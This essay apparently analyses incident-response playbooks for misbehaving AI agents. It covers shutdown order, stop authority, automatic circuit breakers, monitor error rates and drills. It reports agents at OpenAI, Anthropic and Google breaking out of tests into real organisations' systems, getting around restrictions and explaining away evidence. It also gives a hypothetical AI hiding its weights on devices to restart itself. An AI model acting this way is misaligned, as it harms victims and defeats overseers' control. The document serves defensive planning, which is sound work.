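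Existing playbooks rely on the assumptions that there is an attacker, that there is a flaw someone can patch, and that the system will behave the same way next time. The main argument for a new playbook is that these assumptions may fail with an agent.

### No attacker

NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers anything that endangers information or computer systems without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policies. It doesn't require an attacker, so it applies if the invoice agent copies a password into a public folder.

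But it doesn't cover everything an agent can do wrong. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. An agent could move machinery without permission and leave every computer intact. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a slide deck by the current manual's lead author, similarly places AI within the manual's scope when it is the victim or target.

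Without an attacker, responders have to look elsewhere for the cause. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares OpenAI's incident with others at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models had been told their hacking tests were offline, but an outside company had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. Google's Gemini got into three real organisations' systems during tests in May 2026 by guessing one password and finding the other credentials in public repositories.

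An investigator who searched for an intruder in these cases would have found only the agent. The useful evidence was in the instructions, the name of the target and the network settings. Responders still have to investigate the cause, but their checklist should include the task the agent was trying to do.

### No patch

The immediate fix for Anthropic's tests was to close a network connection. OpenAI did have flaws to patch, but after it patched one, its agents used another.

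Anthropic also traced its incidents partly to the models themselves, which explained away evidence and would do harm to achieve a narrow goal. Developers can't fix this overnight, because retraining takes time and they then have to check whether it worked.

Responders often lack a patch for ordinary software too. In its November alert, CISA advises organisations that can't patch something immediately to consider removing it or adding other protections. With an agent, that could mean withdrawing the model, taking away a tool or changing the task.

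Raftari suggests giving agents an approved way to give up, such as reporting that they are blocked or asking for help, and predicts that they would then try to get around restrictions less often on impossible tasks, with little effect on solvable ones. Nobody has run the proposed experiment, but the change would take little effort and addresses what drove the agent's behavior in OpenAI's incident better than a software patch would.

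### No fixed behaviour

A malware playbook can describe what a particular program does, because the same code usually reacts the same way. Agents are less consistent, so a playbook can't assume that an agent will stop or that it will continue. Some of Anthropic's models kept attacking real systems, while an internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. According to Google, Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but only after it had gained access.

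This also makes it harder to tell how far an incident has spread. Responders can search every computer for a known malicious file, but there may be no such file when agents misbehave in different ways. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only when it examined sessions that the first review had left out.

Responders have had playbooks for human intruders for decades, even though human intruders don't have fixed behaviour either. An agent is unusual because it can vary its approach like a person and act at the speed of software. Older guidance often allows people hours or days to understand what is happening and choose a response.

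On balance, the evidence favours keeping the phases. None of the three failed assumptions makes containment, eradication or recovery unnecessary. But changing the examples in an old playbook isn't enough if it still requires a meeting before anyone can stop the agent.

### The October 2026 key practices

The most detailed official attempt to adapt the phases is the *Key Practices* document that NIST, NSA and CISA released in October. Its voluntary advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that use such agents. The document calls them "super intelligence" agents because the US government now prefers that term to AI.

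The document has ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build the organisation's and staff's readiness to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
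| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Some of the preparation would make a later response easier. The agencies recommend using machines once and then discarding them where possible, so that agents have fewer places to leave things for one another. Discarding machines reduces the clean-up but can destroy evidence, so the logs have to be saved elsewhere first. The agencies also recommend letting agents reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that records the traffic.

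Companies should decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now companies have to devise much of the scale themselves. Practice 2 also calls for drills, outside auditors and a way for affected organisations to report problems.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to limit the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The document also includes a category for near misses, where a control incident didn't happen but was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

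Actions that an adversary causes, through a planted email or a deliberately backdoored model, count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

That distinction helps people investigate causes and design fixes, but it is hard to apply to a mixed case. Suppose the invoice agent follows the planted email, finds that the company has blocked its mail tool, and writes its own program to get around the block. The attacker asked only for the invoices, so forwarding them is instructed but writing the program is arguably not. The agencies' wording allows for this because it excludes the injection only as the *primary* cause.

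In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents differently, as significant actions with real-world impact outside the user's intent. This description seems to include the planted email, since the accountant never intended to send invoices to a stranger. It also seems to exclude incidents that stayed inside a test environment, though the document itself includes them.

Companies therefore shouldn't make permission to stop an agent depend on the category, since the agent needs stopping either way.

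### Whether evidence comes before shutdown

Practice 5 is about evidence and practice 6 is about shutdown. If the practices are meant to be followed in numerical order, a company should finish collecting evidence before it stops the agent, which could be disastrous if the agent is deleting records.

Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the Respond stage as collecting and analysing evidence, "then" shutting down the activity. Reading the steps as a sequence is understandable, because the stages run roughly in chronological order.

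The numbers are probably just labels, though. According to the document's introduction, companies should consult and implement the practices continuously throughout an incident, and practice 1 calls for ways to stop an agent rapidly once someone detects a problem. NSA's press release lists planning, recognising, triaging, containing "and then" reporting, with no separate evidence step before containment.

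Reading the whole list as a sequence would also mean that a company restarts its agents (practice 7) before coordinating with the organisations they harmed (practice 8). The agencies are unlikely to have meant this.

Listing evidence collection first may be reasonable because much of it should already be happening. A company whose gateway records every request has started practice 5 before anyone notices the incident, and can continue it without delaying practice 6. The numbering is not a good reason to leave an agent running while someone copies a disk.

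### What the guidance offers victims

In December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticised the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

Practice 8 in the document tells developers to coordinate with affected parties, and the reporting channel in practice 2 should give a victim someone to contact. But both are instructions for the developer, so they help a victim only if the developer knows about the incident, works out who was affected and gets in touch.

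Hugging Face had none of that information when OpenAI's agents broke in. It could close its own flaws and revoke its own credentials, but it couldn't stop the agents' runs or save the records on OpenAI's systems. A playbook for victims would need to cover a different set of problems:

- how to reach someone at the developer who can stop the agents at any hour
- what the victim should send, such as network addresses and times, so that the developer can find the runs
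- which of the developer's records the victim needs, and how soon
- how to proceed if nobody knows which developer's agents are responsible.

CISA's November alert fills part of the gap by telling organisations to write and rehearse playbooks for incidents involving attackers' agents, including break-ins through public-facing systems and exposed credentials. Much of this guidance should also work against an agent that nobody told to attack, since the victim has to close the same security holes. However, the alert doesn't help the victim get the agent stopped at its source.

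The problem may last for some time. NIST's planned work after its May workshop includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Hugging Face was the victim of an attack on its servers by another company's agents, so in that incident it belonged to none of these groups.

### What other guidance says about order

Besides the October practices, there is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released in May (CISA, 2026). It is for organisations that use agents in ordinary work. The RAND report and Gruetzemacher's paper are about much larger emergencies, while Raftari draws lessons from the laboratories' 2026 incidents.

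| Source | What it recommends about order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance, May 2026 | Its main recommendations cover limits and oversight before an incident, and set no order for the response | Most of what to do once an agent misbehaves |
| Somani and colleagues | Detect early, escalate by an agreed procedure, and contain rapidly | The level of danger at which an emergency response should begin |
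| Gruetzemacher | Contain the AI, neutralise the threat, and only then relax containment | When to save evidence, and how to be sure that the threat has gone |
| Raftari | Stop at a limit set beforehand, and restart only after testing a fix for the cause | Which comes first out of isolation, revocation and saving evidence |

The May guidance recommends fitting agents into an organisation's existing security frameworks, which puts the six agencies nearer the first camp. It also recommends limiting an agent's access, managing its identity carefully and monitoring it continuously. These measures reduce the scale of an incident, but responders with only this list would still have to decide which step to take first.

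Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. This matters for the order of remediation steps because containment may fail if the AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects the risk, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may act too late.

Gruetzemacher gives the clearest sequence, for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly. Responders have to neutralise the threat before relaxing containment, because otherwise the AI may resume. In one hypothetical, an AI has split its weights into pieces and hidden them on many people's devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI when it detects reports that authorities are reconnecting the network. A scheduled job that restarts the invoice agent at six is a much simpler version of this.

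Gruetzemacher's order is somewhat flexible. Recovery can begin while the AI is contained but not yet neutralised, although it will be harder. For instance, a city might restore electricity while leaving its data centres disconnected. The only sure way the paper gives to neutralise a hidden AI is to keep some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, and Gruetzemacher doubts that people would accept this.

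OpenAI's incident was far smaller than these scenarios, so it can't show whether such a plan would work. But it supports the basic warning, because OpenAI resumed its tests before dealing with why the agents were breaking out.

Raftari is closer to the incidents that companies face now. The paper's response plan includes revoking credentials, isolating systems, saving traces and notifying victims, but does not put them in order. Someone who followed the list as a sequence would revoke credentials before isolating the machine, which could have triggered Mini Shai-Hulud's trap. The paper is more definite about restarting. The company should fix what caused the incident, not only the last flaw the agent used, and then have testers try to break the revised controls under supervision.

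### Who may order a stop

The people with the most authority are often the hardest to reach quickly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after learning about the risks. If that applied to every suspicious run, an agent could continue for hours while someone prepared a briefing for them.

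Raftari instead recommends an on-call team that can stop all related runs, including those in other departments. OpenAI's research infrastructure, model tests and corporate security each had part of the information, so permission to stop one team's work might not have been enough.

These recommendations are compatible if executives approve the rules in advance and the on-call team applies them. An engineer can stop a run overnight, and executives can decide the next day whether the whole project should remain paused. One person should be able to stop a run, but restarting it should require more than one person's approval.

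Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes and would require higher approval for more damaging ones. The lowest class covers measures within one data centre, and the middle class covers shutting down networks or groups of data centres. The highest class, which would need approval at the highest political level, covers cutting the power supply. This could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water.

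A person with formal authority may not be able to use it. Raftari describes reviewers who routinely approve what an agent recommends because they lack the time or information to check it. To test for this, a company can slip in requests that reviewers ought to reject and count how many they approve. It should also check that reviewers have a working stop button.

How quickly someone must act depends on the harm. A stop prevents harm only if

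alert time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm.

The hour that OpenAI's new procedure allows might have been short enough on 19 July, but an agent that deletes 300 customer records a minute would delete 18,000 in that time. Paging someone faster would help, but the agent would still delete 300 records if that person took one minute to answer.

### What automatic shutdown gains and risks

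Software can stop an agent before a person reads the alert. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range.

Anthropic has introduced something similar for its tests. Raftari reports that the company's classifiers, programs that label actions as safe or suspicious, can block a tool call, end the task and alert a person.

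An agent's behaviour is harder to judge than a share price. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a week, and in two of them the agent tries to do serious harm. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will catch about two real cases and raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 54 is real.

An alarm with about a 1.9% chance of being real may still be good enough for an automatic pause. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm a stop would prevent, is greater than the cost of stopping. If the harm would cost $100,000, a stop is worth up to about $1,900. The company should pause the task if the delay would cost $500, but shouldn't end it automatically if that would throw away $5,000 of work.

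This is a reason to have two thresholds for estimated danger, as Raftari proposes. Software would pause the task for an independent review above the lower threshold, and block the action and end all related runs above the higher one. The estimate would rise with signs such as repeated failure, attempts to get past a restriction, messages between separate runs and loss of monitoring. Raftari wants companies to choose the thresholds before a test begins and to measure both false stops and missed incidents.

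Ending the task could be worthwhile if a second monitor also raises an alarm. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, there is about a 64% chance that an alarm from both is real. But two monitors built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Johnson reports that METR president Chris Painter told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

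Automation also commits the company to an order of steps before it knows what kind of incident it has. A program that revokes every token at the first alert would suit a simple theft but would be wrong for Mini Shai-Hulud. The safest automatic first step is usually one that responders can reverse, such as freezing the agent.

The shutdown mechanism needs protection too. Raftari recommends running it on systems and accounts that the agent can't reach. Gruetzemacher recommends disconnecting the AI by default if the mechanism fails or someone tampers with it. That is sensible for a test environment, but if the agent controls physical equipment that isn't safe when disconnected, a fault in the mechanism could cause an accident.

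False alarms are a reason not to automate the most drastic measures, because a mistaken national power cut could kill people, while a mistaken pause delays some invoices. Gruetzemacher generally leaves the decision to take such drastic measures to humans with very strong evidence, but admits that this evidence may not arrive quickly. The possible exception is an emergency in which people can no longer carry out the shutdown themselves.

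### Drills and data

Advice to hold drills is much more common than published evidence from them. The October practices recommend drills, Somani and colleagues call for regular exercises, and CISA tells organisations to practise collecting disk images and copies of memory. No published trial appears to compare two orders of response steps on a running agent.

Researchers have tested some parts of incident response. MI9's tests measured how often software detected and blocked violations, MemSecBench tested whether agents could clean their own memories, and AIR's tests measured repairs. None included a tired engineer deciding at night whether an alert was real. Real incidents do, but each happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone with another playbook.

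Raftari proposes experiments that would come closer. Researchers would build an imitation company with false identities, deliberate security flaws and no route to the real internet. In some trials the agent would have to break out, and in others someone would have left open a connection to a decoy network. They would measure the time from alert to effective stop, the number of false stops and how much harm the agent did before it was stopped.

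Raftari hypothesizes that fixed stopping rules and a single incident commander will shorten the time between detection and containment, compared with letting staff decide case by case. This seems likely, given what happened at OpenAI on 27 June, but it is still a prediction. Raftari also describes findings that would count against the wider framework, such as ordinary controls working equally well and costing less.

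A realistic agent may be hard to include in a drill. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests. The opposite problem occurred in Anthropic's incidents, where some of its models treated real systems as part of an exercise. Drills are therefore probably better for testing staff and controls than for predicting what the agent will do.

An ordinary company can run a useful drill without a misbehaving agent. It could raise a false alert about the invoice agent early on a Sunday, when the person on call isn't expecting one. It would then time how long that person takes to pause the agent, stop the sub-agents, save the context and confirm from the mail server's records that no more messages are leaving.

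A few successful drills would prove little, just as a quiet week after a restart would. Failures are more informative, because a single one can reveal a specific problem, such as an emergency number that belongs to someone who has left the company.
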